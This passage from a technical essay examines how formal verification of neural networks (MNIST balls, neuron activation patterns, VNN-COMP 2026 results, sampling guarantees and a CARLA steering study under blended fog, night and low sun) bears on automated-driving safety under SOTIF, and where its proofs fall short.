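To see how area 3 has changed, suppose that 10,000 hours are in fact hazardous, though the team cannot know this total. Of these, 6,000 have counterexamples, 3,000 are inconclusive and 1,000 are outside the domain. Suppose also that the team had examined nothing beforehand and that its investigation of the counterexamples correctly identifies all 6,000.

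| Hours in area 3 | "Known" means examined | "Known" means described |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit before verification | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Upper limit afterwards | 180,000 | 30,000 |
| True figure before verification | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| True figure afterwards | 4,000 | 1,000 |

If "known" means examined, the true figure falls by 6,000 hours, all because of the counterexamples, and the upper limit falls by 820,000 hours, 800,000 of them because of the proofs. If "known" means described, neither figure changes. Under either meaning, the car still spends 10,000 hours in hazardous scenarios until the team modifies or restricts it, and no verification result establishes how the network behaves in another 180,000 hours.

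Hours, like counts of scenarios, are not risk. Putze and colleagues propose an upper bound on the probability of a given harm. For every known combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E*, engineers multiply four probabilities, and then add up the products:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(*T*) × P(*B* given *T*) × P(*E* given *B* and *T*) × P(harm given *E*, *B* and *T*).

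A proof that rules out behaviour *B* under condition *T* makes the second factor zero, which removes that product from the sum. If the result is inconclusive, engineers need to estimate the factor from other evidence, or set it to 1 if they have none. A condition that nobody has identified has no product in the sum. Putze and colleagues state their assumption that the harm arises only through combinations that someone has identified, in which case the inequality holds. The inequality therefore cannot bound the risk from unlisted attributes.

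How driving hours divide between proved and inconclusive also depends on the car. Putze and colleagues observe that a system which prefers motorway routes will drive behind trucks more often. A new route planner could therefore shift hours from proved to inconclusive even if the camera network and its proofs stay the same.

The team can also put hours in the wrong row. It places each hour in the table by comparing the hour's conditions with the listed attributes. An hour with fog of 0.8 goes into the last row because the verified domain ends at 0.6. But the team would count an hour with light fog and mud on the lens as proved, because mud is not a listed attribute. If mud takes the camera's pictures outside the verified region for 1% of the 800,000 hours, then 8,000 hours that the team counts as proved have no proof.

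## Handwritten digits: how few unseen inputs fall inside verified regions

A proof that bounds pixel values directly can cover conditions that nobody has listed. Verification teams usually choose a small ball of pixel changes around one sample image, as in the local robustness property of ISO/IEC 24029-2. Each ball contains an enormous number of unexamined images, but perhaps few that a camera would ever take.

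Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* using MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of which form the test set. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The largest balls in the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, had a radius of 0.05. For every digit, the two most similar images in the collection were well over 0.05 apart. Even if a team had proved robustness in a ball of this size around every training image, no test image would lie in a ball around a training image of the same digit. Geng and colleagues therefore put the coverage at 0%, which they inferred from the distances rather than by counting over verified balls.

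Larger balls soon contain counterexamples. In one case, changing each pixel of a training image of a 1 by at most 0.2 produced an image that the network labelled 8. The original 1 was the nearest training image to a test image that was much further away than 0.2.

Better networks would help only at radii below 0.5. Changing every pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so balls of radius 0.5 around a 1 and a 7 overlap, and no network can label every image in both correctly. But shifting a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can change a pixel from black to nearly white, a distance close to 1. Balls small enough to verify therefore contain mostly faint noise and very little of the variation between people's handwriting.

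The MNIST test images are also an easy case, since they come from the same collection as the training images. In SOTIF terms, they resemble an unexamined fog value more than mud on the lens. Mud changes some pixels by far more than 0.05, so it would move a camera image outside its ball. Weather families with a single parameter allow larger changes, but only those their formula produces.

### Regions described by active neurons

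Geng and colleagues proposed describing a region by what happens inside the network. A ReLU neuron is *active* if its output is positive and inactive if it is zero. Images of the same digit tend to activate many of the same neurons, even when their pixels differ a lot. For the digit 1, the method works as follows:

1. Run every training image of a 1 through the network and record which neurons are active.
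2. Choose a threshold δ, such as 0.99. List a neuron as "active" if it was active for at least 99% of the images, and as "inactive" if it was active for at most 1%. Leave out all other neurons.
3. Treat the two lists as a *neuron activation pattern*. An image follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state.
4. Ask a verification tool whether any input at all follows the pattern but receives a label other than 1.

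The last step uses neither a sample image nor a radius, so a proof covers everything in the input space that follows the pattern.

Fixing the neurons' states also simplifies the calculation. In the invented network that separates signs from vehicles by two brightness values, the photographed sign activates both hidden neurons. Whenever both are active, the score is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.45 = 2*x*₂ − 0.45.

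In the square with ε = 0.10, *x*₂ is at least 0.3, so the score is at least 0.15. Plain bound propagation gave a lower bound of −0.05 there, which was inconclusive. The activation pattern alone would not prove the result, because the counterexample with *x*₂ = 0.2 also activates both neurons.

For MNIST, Geng and colleagues used a network with four layers of 256 neurons and counted the test images that follow each pattern. The last two columns add up their counts for all ten digits:

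| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images that follow their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

A lower δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer images satisfy them all. Setting δ = 0.99 does not capture 99% of the images, because each listed neuron may have a different 1% of exceptions, and these add up over hundreds of neurons.

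At δ = 0.99, the verification tool Marabou proved that every input following the pattern for 1 receives the label 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Geng and colleagues describe this as recalling 84% of the MNIST data, but the proof they report over the whole input space is for the digit 1 only, so the proved region contains just under 10% of the full test set. With similar proofs for the other nine digits, the share would be 78%, though 1 is probably a favourable case because images of a 1 are much more alike than those of other digits.

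At δ = 1.00 the pattern covers 99% of the test images of the digit 1, but it is too loose to verify. Even within a ball of radius 0.2 around one image, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels.

### What a neuron pattern does not describe

A fog range from 0 to 0.6 describes road conditions, so an engineer can write it into an operational design domain and use weather records to estimate how often a car will drive in such fog. The engineer can do neither with a pattern of a few hundred neuron states. To find out how much driving falls inside the pattern, the engineer has to run the network on recordings, which contain only the conditions that the recording vehicles met.

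As with local robustness, the proved label can still be wrong. At δ = 0.99, 24 test images followed the pattern of a digit other than their official label. Geng and colleagues show examples and argue that the official labels are wrong, since a person would read the digits as the network does. In a similar disagreement on the road, the network could equally be the one that is wrong.

Combining patterns with balls can also exclude known counterexamples from the verified region. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known counterexamples nearby and restricted each ball to inputs that also follow the digit's pattern. With δ = 0.99, all seven restricted balls passed verification at radius 0.05, and six passed at 0.3. The network had not changed and still failed on the old counterexamples, which now lay outside the verified regions. A SOTIF team would have to keep those counterexamples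 on its list of potential triggering conditions.

Patterns are more practical to check than weather attributes because a car's computer can read the neuron states for every image it processes, while the car may have no reliable way to measure fog strength. Geng and colleagues suggest that a verified pattern could serve as a certificate for an individual prediction. The certificate would cover an image affected by an unlisted cause, such as mud, if the image still followed the pattern.

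### Wider patterns and boxes learned from data

Each neuron in a pattern adds a condition, so removing neurons can only enlarge the region. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest pattern that still permits a proof. Their basic method removes one neuron at a time, reruns the verification tool, and leaves the neuron out if the proof still succeeds. Because this takes many slow runs, they also developed a faster method that estimates the necessary neurons from counterexamples and runs the tool only at the end.

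ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, illustrates the gain. In one type of head-on encounter, its network outputs "weak left" across an irregularly shaped set of positions. Boxes around three sample positions covered 4.23% of that set, while a pattern learned from the same three positions covered 10.61%. A pattern learned from the entire set covered 26.36%, and removing unnecessary neurons from it raised its coverage to 32.43%. Even in a problem small enough to draw on a page, about two thirds of the set remained outside the verified region.

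Scale was an obstacle: for VGG-19, a large image classifier, the researchers could estimate the important neurons but found formal verification impractical.

In *AutoSpec*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) criticise activation patterns for depending on the network's architecture and scaling poorly. They return to defining regions by input features, but set the boundaries automatically. A *decision tree* splits labelled data by one feature at a time until the examples in each group have similar correct outputs. Each group gives a box, such as "feature 1 between 0.2 and 0.5 and feature 2 between 0.3 and 0.7", and the outputs the network should produce there. In four applications from computer systems, a field that includes video streaming, these boxes scored up to 53% higher than human-written specifications on a measure that combines accuracy with coverage of the data.

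An engineer can interpret such a box if its features have names, but the tree cannot split on a feature that nobody recorded, such as dirt on the lens. The box's statistical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. With 50,000 data points, an observed accuracy of 97% gives a guaranteed accuracy of 96.45% at 95% confidence. The formula counts an error only when a point lies in the box and has an output that the box rules out, but it divides the number of errors by all 50,000 points. A box that contained 500 points and was wrong about all of them would therefore still have an accuracy of 99%. The guarantee also assumes that the box was fixed in advance, but the tree chooses its boxes from the same data.

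### What verification tools can settle in 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since the MNIST experiment. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 *instances*, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, settled 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

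The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Many of the image problems concern pixel balls. Other properties include whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, whether a larger input always produces a larger output, and whether a safety condition holds in every state of a small control system. The results for α,β-CROWN on five sets of problems show how uneven the picture is:

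| Task | Parameters | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Classifying small images (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

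The sentence classifier accounts for almost a third of all instances. Without it, the share of instances settled falls from 94% to 91%. "Settled" includes counterexamples, and the designers of several benchmarks removed easy cases, so neither figure is a pass rate for networks.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. For the largest network, the tool proved all 18 properties, which concern changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. The traffic sign networks are far smaller, but most of their parameters are restricted to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any property of them. The most accurate of these networks recognises 96.45% of German test signs.

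Whether a verifier can prove a property depends as much on the size of the region as on the size of the network. On a benchmark for indoor robots, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties about camera movement, but the benchmark used movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

The proofs themselves also warrant some caution. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers can check counterexamples, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. One tool reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but this benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a mistake. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goals include proofs that others can check.

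### Guarantees from sampling

Some researchers give probabilistic guarantees for networks that cannot be verified by proof. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) choose a set of inputs and a probability distribution over it. They run the network on about 4,000 inputs drawn from this distribution and enclose the outputs in a simple region. Then they draw 8,000 new inputs, measure how far each output falls outside the region, and enlarge the region enough to cover all of these outputs except the farthest one.

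If more than one input in 1,000 had an output outside the enlarged region, the chance of seeing at most one such case in 8,000 draws would be at most about 0.3%. This gives 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs from the distribution have outputs inside the region. The network passes if the region contains no unsafe output.

The computing time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so the method can handle networks of the kind that cars use to label every pixel of a street scene. Hashemi and colleagues applied it to a network with 12.5 million parameters and images of 720 by 960 pixels, and each analysis took about 18 minutes on average. They also analysed a network with 65.9 million parameters, at 99% coverage instead of 99.9%.

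*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) includes this kind of analysis in a general verification tool. The paper reports tests on three of the 72 properties in a competition benchmark for object detection. Each passed in about two minutes, with 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence. α,β-CROWN has since proved 66 of the 72 outright, so sampling is more useful for larger networks.

Tumlin and colleagues point out that the computed region, unlike one established by proof, may omit the outputs of some inputs. A network that fails on one input in 100,000 could easily pass, even though a counterexample exists. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. Coverage of 99.9% allows 108 of them to have outputs outside the region, though these need not all be errors.

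Even that calculation assumes that images on the road follow the distribution from which the engineers sampled. In one experiment, Hashemi and colleagues darkened randomly selected bright pixels, which is a reasonable test but not a model of traffic. If engineers could sample a triggering condition as it occurs on the road, the resulting probability would be useful for SOTIF. They could use it in the risk bound of Putze and colleagues as the probability of hazardous behaviour under that condition, which would be small rather than the zero that a proof would justify.

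### Reading a table of certified accuracy

Researchers often summarise verification results as *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved the network robust throughout a ball of a given radius. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to be easy to verify. The first three rows below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cars and lorries, and the last is for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

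| Network and radius | Correct | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

In the first row, 34% of the images have no certificate. The network mislabels 16.46% of all images, the tool ran out of time on 6.58%, and the remaining 10.92% presumably have counterexamples. A SOTIF analyst would treat these groups differently, and so needs their separate percentages as well as the 66.04% of images that are certified.

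Certified accuracy can also rank networks wrongly. At 2/255, the wider network has a lower certified accuracy than the other, but more of its images are undecided. If every undecided image were robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the other 72.62%.

The figure gives some information about unexamined images from the same source as the test set. There is about a 66% chance that the first network labels such an image correctly and that a tool could prove the network robust around it. This is useful evidence about small disturbances, such as sensor noise, that change each colour value by no more than 2 steps out of 255.

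Each new photograph would still need its own proof, which can take many minutes. The 66% estimate is not the share of new photographs that lie inside already verified balls. On MNIST, with a larger radius, that share was zero. The estimate also stops applying when the source of the images changes, for instance when mud covers part of the lens. Recording 66% of a fleet's driving hours as "proved" would therefore include images that no tool has checked.

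## Simulated steering in fog, at night and in low sun

If a ball of pixel changes is large enough to contain a night-time photograph, most of the images in it are ones no camera could take, and a proof over the whole ball would be very hard to obtain. Researchers can instead verify the network on a much smaller set, such as the blends between a clear image and a foggy image of the same scene. The only unknown is then the strength of the fog, however many pixels the images have.

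Varying weather through a single parameter has precursors in image classification. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) presented a framework for verifying classifiers against image changes that a few parameters can describe, such as changes in brightness and contrast. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treated every image on the line from a clear handwritten digit to a fogged one as the same digit in a different amount of fog, and gave a method for altering a network to classify all of them correctly.

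Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied the idea to steering in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, so they could compare each verification result with what the simulated car did.

### Two roads and four networks

The car, a simulated Tesla Model 3, drove at a constant 20 mph. A network received images from one front camera and controlled only the steering. The car drove a highway loop in both directions and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial. The tightest corners had radii of 45 to 63 metres on the highway and 22 to 27 metres on the arterial. An expert controller took over at the arterial's two intersections, and the team excluded the intersections from every measurement.

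Large networks are harder to verify, so for each road the team trained a large "teacher" network and then trained two small "student" networks to imitate it. They verified only the students, which had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons. One student, the *clear-trained* network, learned only from clear conditions. The other, the *mixed-trained* network, also learned from fog, night and low sun. Before verification, the team made sure that each network could keep its lane in every condition it was trained on.

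On the arterial, low sun changed the images more than fog or night did. At that sun angle, the surrounding terrain shades the whole road and there is no artificial light. At night, when the sun is below the horizon, the simulator switches on the headlights.

For each camera *pose* *p*, meaning a position and viewing direction, the team rendered one clear image and one degraded image. The declared domain at that pose consists of the blends

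*x*ₚ(*s*) = clear image + *s* × (degraded image − clear image), with 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 1.

The blend is the clear image at *s* = 0 and the fog, night or low sun as CARLA renders it at *s* = 1. Both images have to come from exactly the same pose, or the blend would mix a change of weather with a change of viewpoint. Matching the pose is easy in a simulator but nearly impossible on a real road. The team considered ACDC, a collection of real photographs that pairs bad-weather views with clear ones, but rejected it because the two photographs in each pair come from separate drives.

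### From lane width to a steering tolerance

A verifier needs a limit to check the steering against. The simulated lane is 3.5 metres wide, and the car is 2.164 metres wide including its mirrors. A centred car therefore has (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, to spare on each side.

Suppose the steering is wrong by a constant small angle δ, in radians. A car with wheelbase *L* and speed *v* then turns away from its correct heading at a rate of *v*δ/*L*, so after *t* seconds its heading is off by *v*δ*t*/*L*. Its sideways speed is *v* times that heading error. Adding up the sideways movement over *T* seconds gives an offset of

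*y* = *v*²*T*²δ / (2*L*).

The wheelbase is 3.005 metres and 20 mph is 8.9408 metres per second. Ghalan and colleagues set *T*, the time for which a steering error persists before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane, to 1.85 seconds. The error that uses up the whole 0.668 metres is then

δ = (2 × 3.005 × 0.668) / (8.9408² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees.

The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, and 0.84 / 70 gives the tolerance of 0.0120.

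The 1.85 seconds is the only fitted number in this calculation. The team chose it from the steering bias at which highway laps began to leave the lane, and used it unchanged on the arterial. On the highway, *T* can vary within a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end without changing any verdict. They report no such range for the arterial, where some results lie much closer to the limit. The tolerance is also inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At 40 mph and the same *T* it would be 0.0030, so none of the proofs carry over to a faster car.

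### The average over 133 poses

The verifier checked one pose every eight control steps, or about every 14 metres, for a total of 133 poses on the arterial. At each pose, it used bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on how far any blend could move the steering from the network's output on the clear image. To keep the bounds tight, the team divided the range of blend strengths into 16 intervals and bounded each one separately.

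They then averaged these deviations over the whole road. A network passed if the average stayed within ±0.0120 for every possible choice of strengths, where each pose could have a different strength. They averaged because a steering error that soon reverses hardly affects the car's path, while one that keeps its direction pushes the car out of its lane. They had first tested the worst single image, but networks that drove cleanly failed that test.

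Running the network on 1,330 blended images would find the worst of the 10¹³³ possible combinations of ten strengths at each of 133 poses. Each pose contributes to the average separately, so the worst combination is the worst strength at each pose. Ghalan and colleagues point out that nobody could ever drive or sample that many combinations, which is true of driving, but the calculation doesn't require it. The bound adds coverage of the strengths between those ten. For networks like these, an exact answer may be possible. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for cutting the line between two inputs into segments on each of which a ReLU network is exactly linear, so the largest output always lies at the end of a segment.

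A more serious problem is that an average over a whole lap can hide a dangerous stretch, so proving this property doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane. Suppose fog causes a steering error of three times the tolerance at five consecutive poses, which take more than six seconds to drive, and none elsewhere. By the formula above, the car would leave its lane after about 1.1 seconds. But the average error would be 15/133, or 0.11, of the tolerance, and the network would pass easily. Letting the strength vary from pose to pose stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling, but the other 128 poses would still dilute a large local error.

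### Driving results against proofs

The team drove three laps for each combination of network, road and condition. The table gives the car's largest distance from the lane centre, which must not exceed 2.19 feet, and the verification result.

| Road and network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.91 ft | 1.32 ft, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
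| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.39 ft | 0.37 ft, proved | 0.85 ft, proved | 0.54 ft, proved |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 1.37 ft | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 1.30 ft | 1.95 ft, not proved | 1.00 ft, not proved | 2.19 ft, proved |

The clear column has no verification results because deviation is measured from the clear image and is therefore zero there. The driving and verification results agree in ten of the other twelve cases, and the car kept its lane in all five cases with a proof.

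This is encouraging but limited evidence. The six highway agreements are weaker evidence because the team fitted *T* to highway laps. The arterial was a new test, but it produced only one proof, for a car that used the entire 2.19 feet. A much simpler rule, that a network keeps its lane in exactly the conditions it was trained on, gets eleven of the twelve cases right. The team's procedure favors this rule, though, because they verified a mixed-trained network only once it could drive in all four conditions.

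The arterial was difficult for other networks too. Ghalan and colleagues produced sixteen more mixed-trained students for it and drove 83 laps against a stricter limit, and none passed. Even the teacher used 70 to 77% of the available room in fog. Network size, image resolution and bad luck in training did not explain the difference between the roads when the team tested them, and they conclude that the road itself is responsible. The verifier could not vary road geometry, so each proof covers only one set of poses on one road.

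### Worse in partial fog than in full fog

The most interesting results concern strengths that nobody drove. For each case the team computed the average steering bias at full strength, then searched for the single strength that made it worst. Where that search did not settle the matter, they also looked for a damaging mixture of strengths along the road. These are the results for four arterial cases, as multiples of the tolerance, so that anything beyond ±1 is a violation:

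| Case | Full strength | Worst single strength | Mixture of strengths | Laps at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at *s* = 0.41 | | Left lane |
| Clear-trained, low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at *s* = 0.60 | | Left lane |
| Mixed-trained, fog | Within ±1 | Within ±1 | 1.179 | Kept lane |
| Mixed-trained, night | Within ±1 | Within ±1 | −1.210 | Kept lane |

The last two rows show why the mixed-trained network drove cleanly in fog and at night but the proof still failed. A lap applies one strength to the whole road, and the team found no single strength that pushes the average over the limit. The property they tried to prove was stricter because it lets each pose have its own strength. If each pose gets the strength that pushes the steering furthest in the same direction, the average exceeds the limit. The team found specific strengths at which the network's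 actual outputs break the limit, so loose bounds were not the cause and no correct verifier could have proved the property.

It is unclear whether such a mixture matters on a road. Fog can be patchy, but the patches would have to match the network's weak points every 14 metres. A road that alternates between daylight and darkness at that spacing is harder to imagine. Requiring all poses to share one strength would have been closer to the conditions in a single lap, but it would have excluded patchy fog.

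The first two rows are the study's evidence for failures between tested conditions. An engineer who computed the bias only in clear conditions and in full fog would find it acceptable in both and miss the violation in between. On the arterial, the clear-trained network copes with thick fog but not with some thinner fog. Its bias also exceeds the acceptable level at intermediate levels of low sun, by a wide margin.

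The fog violation is much weaker evidence. It exceeds the tolerance by 1%, and the tolerance depends on the fitted value of *T*, 1.85 seconds. If *T* were 1.83 seconds, the tolerance would be about 2% larger and the violation would disappear. At 1.5 seconds, roughly the time human drivers take to react to a surprise, the tolerance would be 52% larger. Only the low-sun violation would then remain of the four in the table, at about 1.23.

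### Why the failed laps need another explanation

Ghalan and colleagues connect the two clear-trained cases to the failed laps. The car left its lane every time, although a bound at full strength would have passed it as safe. The worst strength was an intermediate one, and they write that the failure was between the test cases.

The inference does not hold up because the team drove those laps at full strength, where the computed bias was 0.69 and 0.37 of the tolerance. The camera never received an image with a strength of 0.41 or 0.60, so the network's response to such images cannot have caused these failures. They had a cause at full strength that the road average did not capture.

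The clear-trained network also left its lane in low sun on the highway, even though its average bias stayed within tolerance at every strength. The bias was no worse at any intermediate strength than at full strength. Altogether, the clear-trained networks failed in five cases, and in three of them the average bias at the strength driven was within tolerance.

One likely cause is dilution, since a momentary mistake can cause a crash but barely changes an average error. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared steering errors on recorded images with driving performance in CARLA for 45 trained networks. Among the better half of these, the correlation between mean squared error and success was only 0.39. Two networks with similar errors drove very differently, and one of them crashed in every trial, usually because it mistimed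 a turn or took it in the wrong direction. They also note that a lasting bias in one direction inevitably ends in a crash, which lends some support to the reasoning behind the steering tolerance. But when they added up errors over successive steps to capture this, the correlation with driving did not improve.

The choice of reference is another possible cause. The verifier measures how far fog moves the steering from the network's output on a clear image, and that output may itself be wrong. On the arterial, the clear-trained network strayed up to 1.37 feet from the lane centre in clear conditions, but the tolerance is calculated for a car that starts in the centre with all 2.19 feet available. A bias of 0.69 corresponds to about another 1.5 feet. If both errors occurred in the same place and direction, the car would be about 2.9 feet off centre and out of its lane. The same sum for low sun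 gives 2.18 feet, just under the 2.19-foot limit.

Once the car starts to drift, its camera is no longer at the poses where the team captured the images, and the bias computed at those poses may not apply. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this drift first among the structural reasons why results on recorded data disagree with *closed-loop* tests, in which the system's own steering determines what it sees next. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two side-facing cameras, which show roughly what a car sees when it has drifted, the correlation rose to 0.77.

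Newer measures based on recorded data rank driving systems more accurately. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score and closed-loop performance across eight methods, but the score still ranked some pairs in the wrong order, and the correlation for its collision component was only 0.45. Even a good ranking would not show whether a particular car leaves its lane in a particular bend.

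### The tests that are still missing

Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence for failures between test cases preliminary. They describe the intermediate strengths as "worthy of their own closed-loop testing campaign" and plan to carry out such tests in future work.

The CARLA simulator can produce the conditions needed for these tests. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, varied fog and the height of the sun in CARLA to test how well five detection networks recognise a stop sign, and found that poor light from these two causes did the most harm. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, ran closed-loop tests in which they altered the camera images of a lane-keeping network while it drove, using five strengths for each kind of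 change. With artificial fog, the car failed in 23 of 50 runs in one simulator and in 5 of 50 in another, so a result from CARLA alone may not hold elsewhere. They also warn that pooling results from the five strengths can hide what happens at one of them.

One useful experiment would be to feed the network images blended at a strength of 0.41 while it drives, to test whether the computed bias predicts where the car goes. Another would be to set CARLA's own fog to an intermediate density, to test whether the blended images resemble thinner fog.

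No network in the study kept its lane in clear conditions and in full fog but left it somewhere in between, which would have been the strongest evidence for a failure between test cases. Some clear-trained networks did worse at an intermediate strength than at full strength, but they also failed at full strength, so an ordinary drive was enough to expose them. The mixed-trained network passed at full strength, and the search found no single strength at which it broke the limit.

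### A blend is not a thinner fog

The standard formula for fog in an image, Koschmieder's law, shows how a blend differs from the real thing. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used it to add fog of three densities to CARLA scenes. The share of an object's contrast that reaches the camera is

*t* = exp(−β*d*),

where *d* is the object's distance and β is larger in denser fog. In their densest fog β is 0.06 per metre, which leaves 5% of the contrast at 50 metres. Blending the clear and foggy images at strength *s* leaves a share of 1 − *s* + *s* × *t* instead. The table compares a blend at 0.41 with a uniform thinner fog chosen to match it at 10 metres.

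| Distance | Full fog | Blend at *s* = 0.41 | Uniform thinner fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 82% | 82% |
| 20 m | 30% | 71% | 66% |
| 50 m | 5% | 61% | 36% |
| 100 m | 0.2% | 59% | 13% |

In the blend, even the most distant object keeps 59% of its contrast, because the clear image makes up 59% of the picture. In uniform fog, contrast keeps falling with distance. The difference is small for lane markings just ahead of the car, so the blend may still be a fair approximation for slow steering. CARLA's fog uses different settings from Koschmieder's formula, so the exact percentages would differ there.

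Blended lighting can also be unrealistic. CARLA's headlights are either on or off, but halfway along the night family they are half on. As the real sun sinks, shadows move and darken some stretches of road before others, whereas a blend darkens the whole road at once. The violation of 1.87 in low sun may therefore occur on images that no real evening would produce. A real evening may also include unsafe lighting that the blends miss, which affects the proofs as much as the violations.

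*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) instead proposes training a generative network to learn how a change such as bad weather alters images, then verifying over every image the generator can produce within declared limits. This could give more realistic intermediate images than a straight blend, but the proof would depend on how well the generator has learned the change.

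### What the blends add to a list of triggering conditions

The team had listed fog as an attribute and rendered it at full strength, but had never driven through thinner fog, such as fog of strength 0.41. Calculation alone then pointed to this value and to low sun at 0.60, and each case took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Both are now good candidates for a list of potential triggering conditions.

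If a drive confirmed the low-sun result, the scenario would move from area 3 to area 2, provided that "known" means "examined". The team would have found it by searching strengths within a set they had already declared. Sampling ten strengths per pose would probably have found it too, because the bias has to rise from zero in clear conditions to a peak and then fall.

The five proofs are harder to translate into scenarios. They cover every strength of the blend, but only at one control step in eight, so the network steers by seven unverified images between verified poses. A car a few centimetres further to the left also produces slightly different images from those the team captured. The proofs therefore fall short of the first two of the three conditions that link a proof about inputs to a scenario, namely that every input lies in the verified region and that the property rules out hazardous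 behaviour.

### Rain, and a fog formula that looked right

The team tried to include rain but had to leave it out. CARLA draws rain with a random element that changes over time, so a rainy image contains one random arrangement of drops. Blending it with a clear image only makes those drops fainter or stronger. The verifier would cover that one arrangement at every strength, but none of the other arrangements that the car meets a fifth of a second later.

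Unlike most gaps in the declared domain, rain is one that everybody knows about. It is left out because there is no suitable formula for it, but it can still be tested in simulation. When Lambertenghi and colleagues added rain to their simulator, their lane-keeping network completed 42% of the test roads, compared with 64% in normal conditions. A team that relied on verification would need a separate argument for rain, based on tests like these.

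Ghalan and colleagues had first tried to model fog with Koschmieder's formula itself, because its one free parameter has a physical meaning that an engineer could compare with weather data. The formula reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in pixel values over the road area (*R*² = 0.848). But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so the team abandoned the formula. Their analytic models of night failed in the same way.

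Images produced by a formula can thus look right to a person and score well on similarity, yet still provoke the wrong behaviour. Panwar and colleagues found a related problem with software that removes fog from images before a detector processes them. Standard measures of image similarity poorly predicted whether the cleaned-up images helped the detector. For verification, the relevant comparison is between the network's outputs on artificial and real images, and a proof about fog does not include it.

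Ghalan and colleagues made the comparison against CARLA, whose fog is also a computer graphics effect. If the network reacts differently to two artificial fogs that look much alike, it may react differently again to real fog, and the researchers cannot tell from this study which of the two is closer to real fog. Panwar and colleagues explain that this is hard to check on the road because real fog comes with changes in light and traffic, and testers can record its density but not control it.

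CARLA's source code lists fourteen weather settings, including separate ones for fog density, the distance at which fog starts and how it thins with height, and others for cloud, dust, wetness and the position of the sun. Each family in the study uses only two combinations of these settings, one clear and one degraded, and covers the range between them by blending the two images. Ghalan and colleagues want to add rain, snow, glare and dust, and combinations of disturbances. With 16 pieces per strength, each disturbance added to a combination would multiply the number of bounds per pose by 16.

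## Runway and traffic sign images under camera movement

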